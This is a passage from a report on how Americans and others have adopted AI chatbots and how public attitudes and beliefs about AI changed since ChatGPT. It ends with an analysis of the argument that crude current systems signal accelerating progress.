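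Daily use differs even more, at 24 percent in Pew's survey and 8 percent in Ipsos's, which counted people who used AI on six or seven days. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day would probably tell Pew that they use it daily, but Ipsos would put them in the group for two to five days. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) has since changed the top answer to "5 or more days", starting with the October 2026 survey, the first of a monthly series. This classifies office workers more sensibly, but the share in the top group can't be compared with March's as a result.

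Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), an adoption monitor updated on 18 November 2026, gives a higher figure for generative AI, which includes image and video tools as well as chatbots. It reports that 62 percent of Americans used generative AI for work or in private life by May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of these users did so every week and about a quarter every day, so roughly 15 percent of the people surveyed used it daily.

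Estimates of use at work vary even more. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup found that half of employees used AI in their work, 28 percent at least a few times a week and 13 percent daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). That half includes people who use it only a few times a year (O'Brien and Sanders, *How Americans are using AI at work, according to a new Gallup poll*, 2026). In the same month, 38 percent of employed people told Pew that they used chatbots for tasks at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025, which gave 18 percent for firms, 41 percent for workers and 78 percent in a poll of senior leaders. The trends also differ between surveys. Stanford's monitor reports that Gallup's series and one other are still rising towards 50 percent, while a third has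 fallen.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming compared generative AI with two earlier technologies. They reused questions about computers that the Current Population Survey, a US government sample survey, first asked in 1984. In questions such as "Do you use a computer for your job?", they replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI". They surveyed about 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. They first defined generative AI, and the quarter of respondents who had never heard of it skipped the remaining questions and were counted as non-users. A second panel, from a different company, gave nearly the same result, and their figure for ChatGPT was within two points of Pew's for the same age group.

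One survey found that 39.6 percent of respondents used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, 20 percent used PCs three years after their launch, and 20 percent used the internet after two. Generative AI and PCs spread at almost the same rate at work, where 27 percent of workers used generative AI after two years and 25 percent used computers after three. Generative AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34 percent used generative AI and only 5 percent had used a PC at the same stage.

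The calculation requires a starting date for each technology, and more than one date is defensible. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that three popular computers went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. The table's earlier dates for generative AI and the internet were added for this report.

| Technology | Their launch date | Adoption | Years since | An earlier date | Years since |
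|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 40% in 2024 | 2 | 2020, GPT-3 | 4 |
| PC | 1981, IBM PC | 20% in 1984 | 3 | 1977, Apple II and others | 7 |
| Internet | 1995, commercial traffic | 20% in 1997 | 2 | 1991, World Wide Web | 6 |

If the start dates for generative AI, the internet and the PC all move earlier, generative AI is still well ahead. If only generative AI's start moves back, to 2020, its lead over the internet shrinks to about four points. This assumes internet adoption of about 36 percent in its fourth year, an estimate based on its rise from 20 percent in the second year to 60 percent in the seventh. There is good reason not to use 2020, since hardly anyone outside the industry could use GPT-3 directly. The comparison of use at work is much more sensitive to the choice of start date. Moving generative AI's start to 2020 would put it slightly behind the PC,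 while moving the PC's start to 1977 would put generative AI far ahead.

The speed of adoption is also limited evidence of the technology's value. A PC was expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription, while people could use ChatGPT for free on devices they already owned. Bick and colleagues make this point themselves. An office worker in 1984 used a computer because an employer had paid thousands of dollars for it, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than a free account.

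The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the estimate of use in late 2024 from nearly 40 percent to 45, and of weekly use at work from 23 percent of workers to 27. Both versions describe the same months, so the increase can't be growth. It doesn't seem to come from new respondents either, because the estimate for August 2024 alone also rose, from 39 percent in the first version to the 44.6 percent implied by the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). The economists probably changed how they turn the answers into a national estimate, for instance by weighting respondents differently, but the published abstract gives no reason. The paper's October 2025 revision already had the 45 percent figure but still described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's, while the published version has "faster". A gap that depends on such adjustments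 is too small to support much of an argument about whether generative AI or the PC spread faster at work.

Use reached 54.6 percent in August 2025, according to the revised figures. Stanford's 62 percent for May 2026 appears to continue the same series. If it does, adoption has risen by about ten points a year, with no sign of speeding up or slowing down.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Chatbot use varied most by age. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Income made the next largest difference, with 66 percent of upper-income adults and 41 percent of lower-income adults using them. Seventy percent of Asian Americans did, compared with 46 to 49 percent of White, Hispanic and Black Americans. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to use them. Men's lead over women shrank from 11 points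 in 2024 to three in 2026, though men were still more likely to use chatbots daily (27 percent, compared with 20 percent of women).

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and most of them seem content with that. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy, accuracy or not knowing how. About a fifth of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to use one within a year. If exactly those people did, use would rise from 49 to about 60 percent. But people are poor at predicting whether they will take up a technology, and many of today's users would probably have said in 2023 that they were unlikely to start.

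Pew also asked what people use chatbots for. Of all adults, 42 percent use them to search for information, 25 percent for fun, 24 percent to create or edit images or videos, and 20 percent to seek medical advice. Ten percent use them for emotional support, and among those under 30 the share is a fifth. Four percent of all adults use them for companionship.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's own economists and Deming, used software to sort 1.5 million conversations by topic without people reading them. Nearly 80 percent of the conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Programming and self-expression each made up a small share. Writing was the most common use in messages about work, and users with more education and better-paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

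Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to 73 percent of the total, which surprised an economist writing in National Review. The study covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it misses conversations on the business accounts that companies often buy for their staff. Counting messages also gives heavy users more weight than surveys do. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 46 percent told Ipsos that they used it mostly for personal things and 26 percent mostly for work.

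### Outside the United States

American adults appear to make up about a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users. If 31 percent of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States used ChatGPT in a given week of March 2026, that is some 80 million people, out of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI had just reported. The adults' share may be somewhat higher if OpenAI's total includes duplicate accounts, but the great majority of users must still be people in other countries or American teenagers.

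Chatterji and colleagues estimate that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and found faster growth in lower-income countries than in richer ones. Rich countries started from a higher level, so faster growth elsewhere doesn't mean the gap has closed. Most detailed surveys are American, but a Danish study of workers in eleven occupations, cited by Bick and colleagues, found rates of use at work by age, education and gender similar to those in the United States.

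## How public attitudes and beliefs about AI changed

An attitude towards AI is a feeling about it, such as hope or worry, or a willingness to accept it in some role. A belief about AI is a view, true or false, of what it is, how it works or what it can do. Two people may both worry about AI, one because they think it is very capable and the other because they think it is unreliable and expect employers to use it anyway. A rise in worry therefore does not prove that people have come to see AI as more capable.

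### Concern and excitement in the United States

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) extends the series to late June 2026 with a survey of 3,488 adults.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
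|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. Pew's 2022 survey ran in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few Americans had tried it, so it is a reasonably good baseline. Concern then rose by 14 points and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years. The timing and persistence of the rise make it look like a public turning point.

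Pew changed the question after 2021. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the first version began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". The shares for 2021 and 2022 are almost the same, so the new wording probably made little difference.

Americans have also become more pessimistic about jobs. In 2026, 71 percent thought that AI would lead to fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and only 5 percent expected more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Concern about AI no longer differs much by party, though Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited (56 percent compared with 49 percent).

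A single survey question can mislead because answers depend on its wording and the options offered. Roser, who writes for Our World in Data, therefore compared five surveys from 2026. He accepted only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can produce absurd results. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

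| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May | 3,270 | 9% positive, a larger share negative |
| Quinnipiac University | March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June and July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

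All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the positive minority depends heavily on the question. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which many people chose, and 9 percent answered positively. Quinnipiac's question led nearly everyone to choose one side or the other, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. Both results could describe a public with the same views.

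In September 2026 Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Roser adds these up and concludes that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" can mean a small one. But the question didn't ask how likely people thought the outcome was, so the 73 percent measures concern and shouldn't be quoted as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a hundred has good reason to be very concerned.

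### Countries with more favourable views

The United States is among the countries more worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent. South Koreans had taken AI seriously since AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, so inattention can't explain their low concern.

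The contrast is larger in a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, which asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. About 83 percent of respondents in China agreed, as did 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Part of this gap comes from the samples, because Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in those three Asian countries are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. But only a very large bias could explain the whole gap of about 40 points. American polls alone would make the public reaction to ChatGPT look more uniformly anxious than it was.

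### Did ChatGPT cause the change?

A difference between attitudes measured before and after ChatGPT's release reflects both ChatGPT and everything else that happened in between. Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023, GPT-4 came out, well-known scientists signed letters about extinction, and AI-generated images became convincing enough to fool newspaper readers. Many of these events would not have happened as they did without ChatGPT, so it is hard to decide what counts as its effect. People may change their minds after using ChatGPT, hearing about it, or living through the commotion it started.

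Pew's series was flat from 2021 to 2022, so a forecast for 2023 would have been around 39 percent, far below the actual 52. This is limited evidence that the event changed opinion, because two points make a weak trend, and even a long one would show only that something happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Studies from three European countries are more informative, each in a different way.

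*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey run in Switzerland in January and February 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, and repeated with different respondents in July and August 2023. The first wave had 1,514 respondents and the second had 1,488, with quotas and weights to match the adult population. Respondents were first told that AI meant systems in use today, not the robots in films. They then judged whether it was acceptable for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing candidates for a job interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

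| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Not acceptable at all" | 24% | 30% |
| "Definitely acceptable" | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide | 18% | 26% |
| AI alone may decide | 8% | 7% |

Average acceptance on the five-point scale fell modestly, from about 2.8 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2023. In both years most people preferred some mixture of human and machine. Baumann and colleagues report a statistically significant drop for four of the seven decisions in one part of their paper and for five in another. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and men's only for loans.

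Like all before-and-after studies, the Swiss survey had no comparison group that missed the boom, so Baumann and colleagues write that the boom is "associated" with lower acceptance. The decisions it asked about, such as whether to release a prisoner, also have little to do with what chatbots do. If ChatGPT's arrival did lower acceptance of AI in these decisions, people must have carried a general unease over to other kinds of AI.

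In spring 2022, Danish researchers asked people in the Central Denmark Region whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. In 2024, they put the same question to 5,899 of those people and also asked about ChatGPT. Only 1,195, or 20 percent, had used it, and few of those used it often. Across the whole group, the share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40 to 35 percent, while the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. Views worsened among both ChatGPT users and non-users, but less among users.

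Among the 2,236 people who had been unsure in 2022, 29 percent of those who went on to use ChatGPT now saw mainly benefits, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had 3.2 times the odds of non-users of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure. Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, using ChatGPT was not clearly associated with a shift in either direction, but users were less likely to become unsure.

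Comparing users with non-users is better than a plain before-and-after comparison because both groups lived through the same changes in Denmark between 2022 and 2024. But it isolates the effect of use only if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, and there is reason to doubt that. Before ChatGPT existed, 62 percent of its future users saw mainly benefits in medical AI, compared with 35 percent of future non-users. Even among the unsure, those who later tried ChatGPT may already have been growing more favourable to the technology. The participants were also older than the general population, nearly half had diabetes, and the question concerned only healthcare. In an analysis without the population weights, users who had been unsure were also more likely than non-users to move towards "risks", which suggests that use leads people to form an opinion, but not always a favourable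 one.

If the Danish result is roughly right, first-hand use did not produce the growth in scepticism, but hearing about AI might have. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested this in the Netherlands by surveying a panel four times between January and October 2023, with 1,212 usable respondents at the start and 750 at the end. They also collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT. For each person, they multiplied how often that person read each outlet by the number of these articles the outlet had published in the previous four weeks, then added up the results.

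People with more exposure to such articles were quicker to learn about ChatGPT. Among those who had not heard of it by the previous survey, the model predicts that 54 percent of people with fairly high exposure would have heard of it by the next one, compared with 45 percent of those with fairly low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Average opinion hardly moved on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). It was 3.6 in January and February, 3.3 in spring and 3.6 again in autumn, while awareness rose from 56 to 88 percent. Dubèl and colleagues had expected a moral panic (a burst of exaggerated public alarm) but found none.

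The panel has no answers about ChatGPT from before its release, so it can't show whether opinion had already shifted by January. The researchers estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits, without knowing which articles those people had read. The tone of the coverage also varied little over the months, which would make any effect of tone hard to detect. Even so, the Dutch results are evidence against the simple explanation that alarming newspaper articles frightened the public.

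Together, the studies make it likely that acceptance of AI fell in more than one rich country around 2023, including among people who had never used a chatbot. The most plausible cause is ChatGPT's release and the public argument that followed, but no experiment has shown this. Researchers could still give a chatbot to a random half of today's non-users and compare the two halves after some months, though this would measure only the effect of using one. They can't test the effect of the public argument in the same way, because it's too late to find a public that hasn't heard it.

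### Why use and worry rose together

Nationally, chatbot use and concern about AI are both much higher than in 2022, but they did not rise at the same time. Concern had reached its present level by summer 2023, when about one American adult in five had used ChatGPT. Use then more than doubled while concern stayed level. The age groups differ so much that Pew's figures for ChatGPT use and for concern are worth comparing by age.

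| Age | Use ChatGPT, 2023 | 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 61% | 59% |

Use and concern rose together among the youngest adults, but among people aged 50 to 64, use nearly tripled while concern fell year by year, by 12 points in total. No single effect of use on concern could explain both patterns. Perhaps the older group had feared something vaguer than what they found, while young people met AI just as they were looking for a first job. The surveys can't confirm either explanation, but young people's growing expectation of job losses fits the second.

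People can find chatbots useful themselves and still expect AI to harm society. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30 percent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent that they hurt it. The results were similar for keeping informed. Yet 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent a positive one. Asked about the effect on themselves, 31 percent expected a negative one and 23 percent a positive one. Sixty-three percent said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. A student can find a chatbot very helpful with an essay and still think the world will be worse if every student has one. Some people may even use AI because it worries them, to avoid falling behind colleagues who use it.

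### What people believe AI is

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 48 percent of adults have heard a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29 percent answered with chatbots or named one. Robots and science fiction came next, with 8 percent, followed by images and videos, with 7 percent. Pew had not asked this question before, but it seems very unlikely that chatbots would have led the list in 2021.

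In the attitude surveys too, some of the rise in concern could come from a change in what people understand "AI" to mean. A person who thought of a film robot or a voice assistant when they answered Pew in 2021 may have thought of ChatGPT in 2023, and their feelings about each of these might not have changed. A series that asks about AI in general can't separate a change in meaning from a change in attitude. The Swiss survey partly avoids this problem because everyone in both waves read the same explanation of the term.

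Beliefs about what AI could become are harder to track. *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University in New York, compares surveys of nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and as many others in April 2023. Both surveys asked about a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The 2023 group believed more strongly that such a system is possible and was more opposed to giving it human rights. Both groups weakly favoured building it, with no significant change between them.

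ChatGPT may not explain the growth in belief, because the researchers changed their method between the surveys. In 2021 Google closed the service they had used, so they recruited the second group through Prolific, a paid-study website. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions in late 2024 to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from panels that Ipsos and others had matched more fully to the population. The answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. On Prolific, 64 percent of people had held a conversation with an AI or robot, against 29 percent in the other sample, and somewhat more thought that sentient AI was possible (41 against 35 percent). The Stony Brook result may still be right, but it's weak evidence because the move to Prolific could by itself have made the public look more confident in AI.

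Belief that AI is sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences, has been steadier. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, found in 2021 that 18.1 percent of adults thought some robots or AIs were already sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) put the share at 18.8 percent in 2023, and in the better-matched sample of late 2024 it was 17 percent. The belief did not spread even as hundreds of millions of people began talking to machines that answer in the first person. Still, fewer than half of respondents in 2024 (45 percent) said that no sentient AI existed, and 38 percent were not sure. The survey uses commercial online panels, so the absence of a trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

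The same surveys show that the public, on the whole, takes AI seriously. Pauketat and colleagues say that the American public expects AI with general intelligence, and even superintelligence, within two to five years, earlier than most experts forecast.

### How people think chatbots work, and whether they trust them

Few people seem to know that a chatbot generates its answers from learned probabilities. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses the data. Forty-five percent of respondents thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21 percent thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. About two-thirds therefore held a belief that implies a chatbot cannot make things up. Someone who thinks the answers come from a database will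 take a false one for an error in the records, and has no reason to suspect that a plausible book title was invented.

People who picked the database are less wrong than they would have been in 2022, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The chatbot still generates the text of its answer, even when it relies on pages it found.

People who misunderstand how chatbots work don't always trust them. In a 2024 poll on election information, 8 percent of Americans thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on facts (Fortune, 2024). Chatbots have done better than that when tested. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check some 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. That error rate is bad, but most answers had no major inaccuracies. Despite their distrust, many people use chatbots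 to search for information and even to seek medical advice. Perhaps they check what they read, or perhaps they distrust chatbots in general but believe the particular answer they get, but the polls don't show which.

### Can people tell a chatbot from a person?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the test in 2025 with current language models. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a system at the same time. Interrogators guessing at random would mistake the system for the person half of the time.

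Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of games when it was told to play a young, rather introverted person who used slang, and in 36 percent without that persona. They chose GPT-4o, an older model also tested without a persona, in 21 percent of games, slightly less often than ELIZA, a program from 1966, at 23 percent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen more often than the real humans and so passed the test as Jones and Bergen had set it up.

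The gap between 36 and 73 percent came from a page of instructions, which did not improve the model's ability to reason or remember facts. Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and few tested what the system could do. Five minutes of friendly conversation, about as much testing as many users ever give a chatbot, is a poor way to find out what one is dealing with. ELIZA's 23 percent shows that even a system with very little ability can pass for human some of the time.

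### Jagged ability

Language models have jagged ability: they do very well on some tasks and fail on others that people find easier. A model may write a competent program and then miscount the letters in a word, partly because it processes text as tokens rather than single letters. People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. A person who can explain a proof can nearly always do the arithmetic in it, so a few questions are enough to judge their ability. Users judge chatbots the same way, which leads them to both underestimate and overestimate what chatbots can do. Someone who watches a chatbot fail at a child's puzzle may conclude that it can't help with a contract, and someone who has read its excellent summary of the contract may trust a court case it cites without checking it.

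Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who popularised the term "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 for AI's uneven abilities, measured how this unevenness affects skilled workers. They gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks that suited the model, consultants using it completed 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster, and received much higher ratings from graders. On a business problem designed to be beyond its ability, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The model's wrong analysis was as well written as its correct analyses. Consultants who refused to use GPT-4 because of such failures would have missed the gains on the tasks it suited.

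More capable models do not necessarily reduce this problem. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people who saw a system answer one question changed their expectations of how well it would answer another. They found that when the stakes are high, a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because its successes lead them to trust it on questions it gets wrong. The study included GPT-4, which is long out of date. People also have fewer failures to learn from when a model fails less often. It is not known whether users of late-2026 systems are better at judging where those systems fail.

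### Do people judge AI by old or free versions?

The gap between public belief and measured ability may exist because most people formed their view with an early chatbot or know only the free version of a current one, as the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued in a widely read 2026 essay. Much of the premise is sound. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it. In the Swiss survey of summer 2023, 30 percent had tried ChatGPT but did not otherwise use it, while 15 percent used it regularly.

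There appear to be no good data on the key question of whether using an old or free version leads people to mistaken beliefs about current systems. Researchers would have to record which version people had used and when, and ask them to predict how a current system would do on particular tasks with known results. The polls described above cover brands, frequency of use and general feelings. We don't know how many of the Swiss who tried ChatGPT once have used it again since.

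The available evidence only partly fits the claim that old chatbots taught people to expect too little of AI. The claim would explain why so few people think chatbots are factual, an opinion that suited the systems of 2022 better than later ones. It fits less well with the seven in ten Americans who expect AI to reduce employment, or with the public's expectation of superintelligence within five years, since neither group seems to expect too little. Someone who uses only a free version might still underrate what an agent can do with a spreadsheet, but many of the people who expect job losses have never paid for AI, because far fewer than seven in ten Americans have.

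## The argument that crude systems are an early sign of faster progress

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) told readers that the faults they remembered from the chatbots of 2023 no longer mattered. This is one version of a common argument that current systems are flawed but improving at a rising rate, so what they can do now understates what is coming and how soon. This crude-but-accelerating argument has four premises, though few people who make it set it out in full.

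1. The faults of present systems belong to this stage of development, not to this kind of system.
2. Ability has risen from version to version.
3. Whatever drove the rise will continue.
4. The rate of improvement is itself rising.

Premises 1 to 3 support only the conclusion that the systems will keep improving, perhaps very slowly. The conclusion that progress will get faster also requires premise 4.

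"Faster" is ambiguous when a quantity grows exponentially. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work without help, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs. Suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. It grows by one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that. Each gain is larger than the last, but progress is steady in the sense that the doubling time stays the same. Premise 4 requires the doubling time to shrink. The table compares the steady case with one in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

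| Time horizon | Months needed, steady doubling | Months needed, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours (four working days) | 35 | 29 |
| 1,024 hours (about six working months) | 70 | 46 |
| Infinite | Never | 70 |

The last row comes from the sum 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 and so on, which approaches 70 months as more terms are added. No real system will have an infinite time horizon in six years, so the doubling time can shrink like this only for a limited period. People who assert premise 4 seldom say how long they expect that period to last.

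### What the well-known statements claim

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long report on experiments with an early version of GPT-4. It describes the model at one stage of development, though people often cite it as a forecast. Bubeck and colleagues judged that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI, and that it was often far better than ChatGPT. The closest they came to measuring a trend was asking it three times, over about a month while OpenAI was still developing it, to write code that draws a unicorn. The drawings improved, but they did not extrapolate from them. They also had doubts about premise 1, because the model planned badly in arithmetic and writing, and they thought that going much further might take a new approach, beyond predicting the next word.

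Geoffrey Hinton did extrapolate. When he left Google, he told The New York Times (2023) to compare the technology with that of five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary." If *a* is ability, his rule is

a(2028) = a(2023) + [a(2023) − a(2018)]

which makes the next five years' progress equal to that of the last five. This is premise 3 without premise 4. It can still be frightening, since the language models of 2018 could barely write a coherent paragraph. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the same rule gives exponential growth, but again with a constant doubling time. Hinton also said that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He gave no new date in that interview.

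Ethan Mollick's rule, "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use", implies even less about the pace of progress. It would hold even if the next improvement were tiny and ten years away. In the interview published by Stanford Seed (2024), Mollick said that nobody knows how good AI will get. The host went much further and turned the rule into a claim about speed, telling listeners that today's AI would be nothing compared with what was coming, perhaps within a year or even a week.

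Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have warned for many years about AI that is smarter than people. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they answer no, and write that neither ChatGPT nor earlier language models prompted their worry. Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013. They see no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, but it might also be a decade or more away, and they think that when a technology will arrive is much harder to predict than whether it will. Their case depends very little on the trend in chatbots, so they could still expect another method to succeed if chatbots stopped improving next year.

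Of these five statements, only Shumer's essay contains all four premises. He grants that early versions made things up, but says that current models are unrecognisable compared with those of even six months earlier. He is almost certain that a system that can half do a task today will do it nearly perfectly in six months. He also says that new techniques in 2025 brought "a much faster pace of progress".

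| Statement | 1. Faults of the stage | 2. Ability has risen | 3. Drivers continue | 4. Rate is rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2023 | Doubted | Yes | No claim | No claim |
| Hinton, 2023 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No claim |
| Mollick, 2024 | Assumed | Yes | Yes, at no stated pace | No claim |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Not needed | Yes | Companies will keep trying | No claim |
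| Shumer, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Shumer's essay and its numbers

The essay first appeared on X in February 2026. The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?* reports more than 80 million views, but that count comes from X, whose figures *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls "not-always-reliable". The full essay has a passage on METR's measurements that Fortune's shorter version lacks. According to the summary in @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), AI could complete tasks of about ten minutes a year earlier, then an hour, then several hours, and nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5. The essay says that task length doubles about every seven months and that the doubling time is getting shorter.

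From there, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, Shumer projected that AI would work independently for days within a year, weeks within two years and months within three. This requires less acceleration than the tone of his essay suggests. If the doubling time stays at seven months, five hours grows to two working days after one year, just over a week after two and about a month after three. If it stays at five months, the results are three days, three and a half weeks and over four months, which fits his projection well. The projection therefore doesn't depend on Premise 4, although that premise makes the essay more alarming.

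The essay persuaded some readers and annoyed others. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought it a good overview for people outside the industry. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt*, accepted that AI can finish complex work at record speed but objected to nearly everything else. They feared that Shumer's gloom would push legislators to restrict a tool that gives ordinary people new powers. This objection concerns how to respond to AI and does not dispute the four premises.

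Shumer retreated somewhat in a follow-up post. Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* quotes him as saying that people deserved a warning "even if there's a small chance" of what he expected, and that the strange new world might not come. This weaker claim is much easier to defend. If each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41 percent. That is ample reason to think about one's savings, but it doesn't justify telling readers that they can be almost certain about the next six months.

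### Faults of the stage or of the kind

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, objected to arguments of this sort long before chatbots. He described treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal as the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey can get higher by climbing taller trees, but only up to the height of the tallest tree.

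In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, responds to a similar comparison with towers and hot-air balloons. He argues that physical laws explain why neither can reach the Moon, but nobody has found such a law for language models. Critics have proposed a series of limits that models then exceeded. Carlini proposed one himself in about 2021, when he was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next token would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance which achievement would change their mind.

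This is a good reply to a critic who claims to know where the barrier is, but it doesn't answer Dreyfus's more modest point that early success is not itself evidence that the path is continuous. Carlini more or less agrees with Dreyfus, since he still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential progress and admits he has no idea what. But the charge of a first-step fallacy applies only to arguments with a distant goal. Someone who predicts that next year's chatbots will make fewer mistakes isn't assuming a continuous path to AGI.

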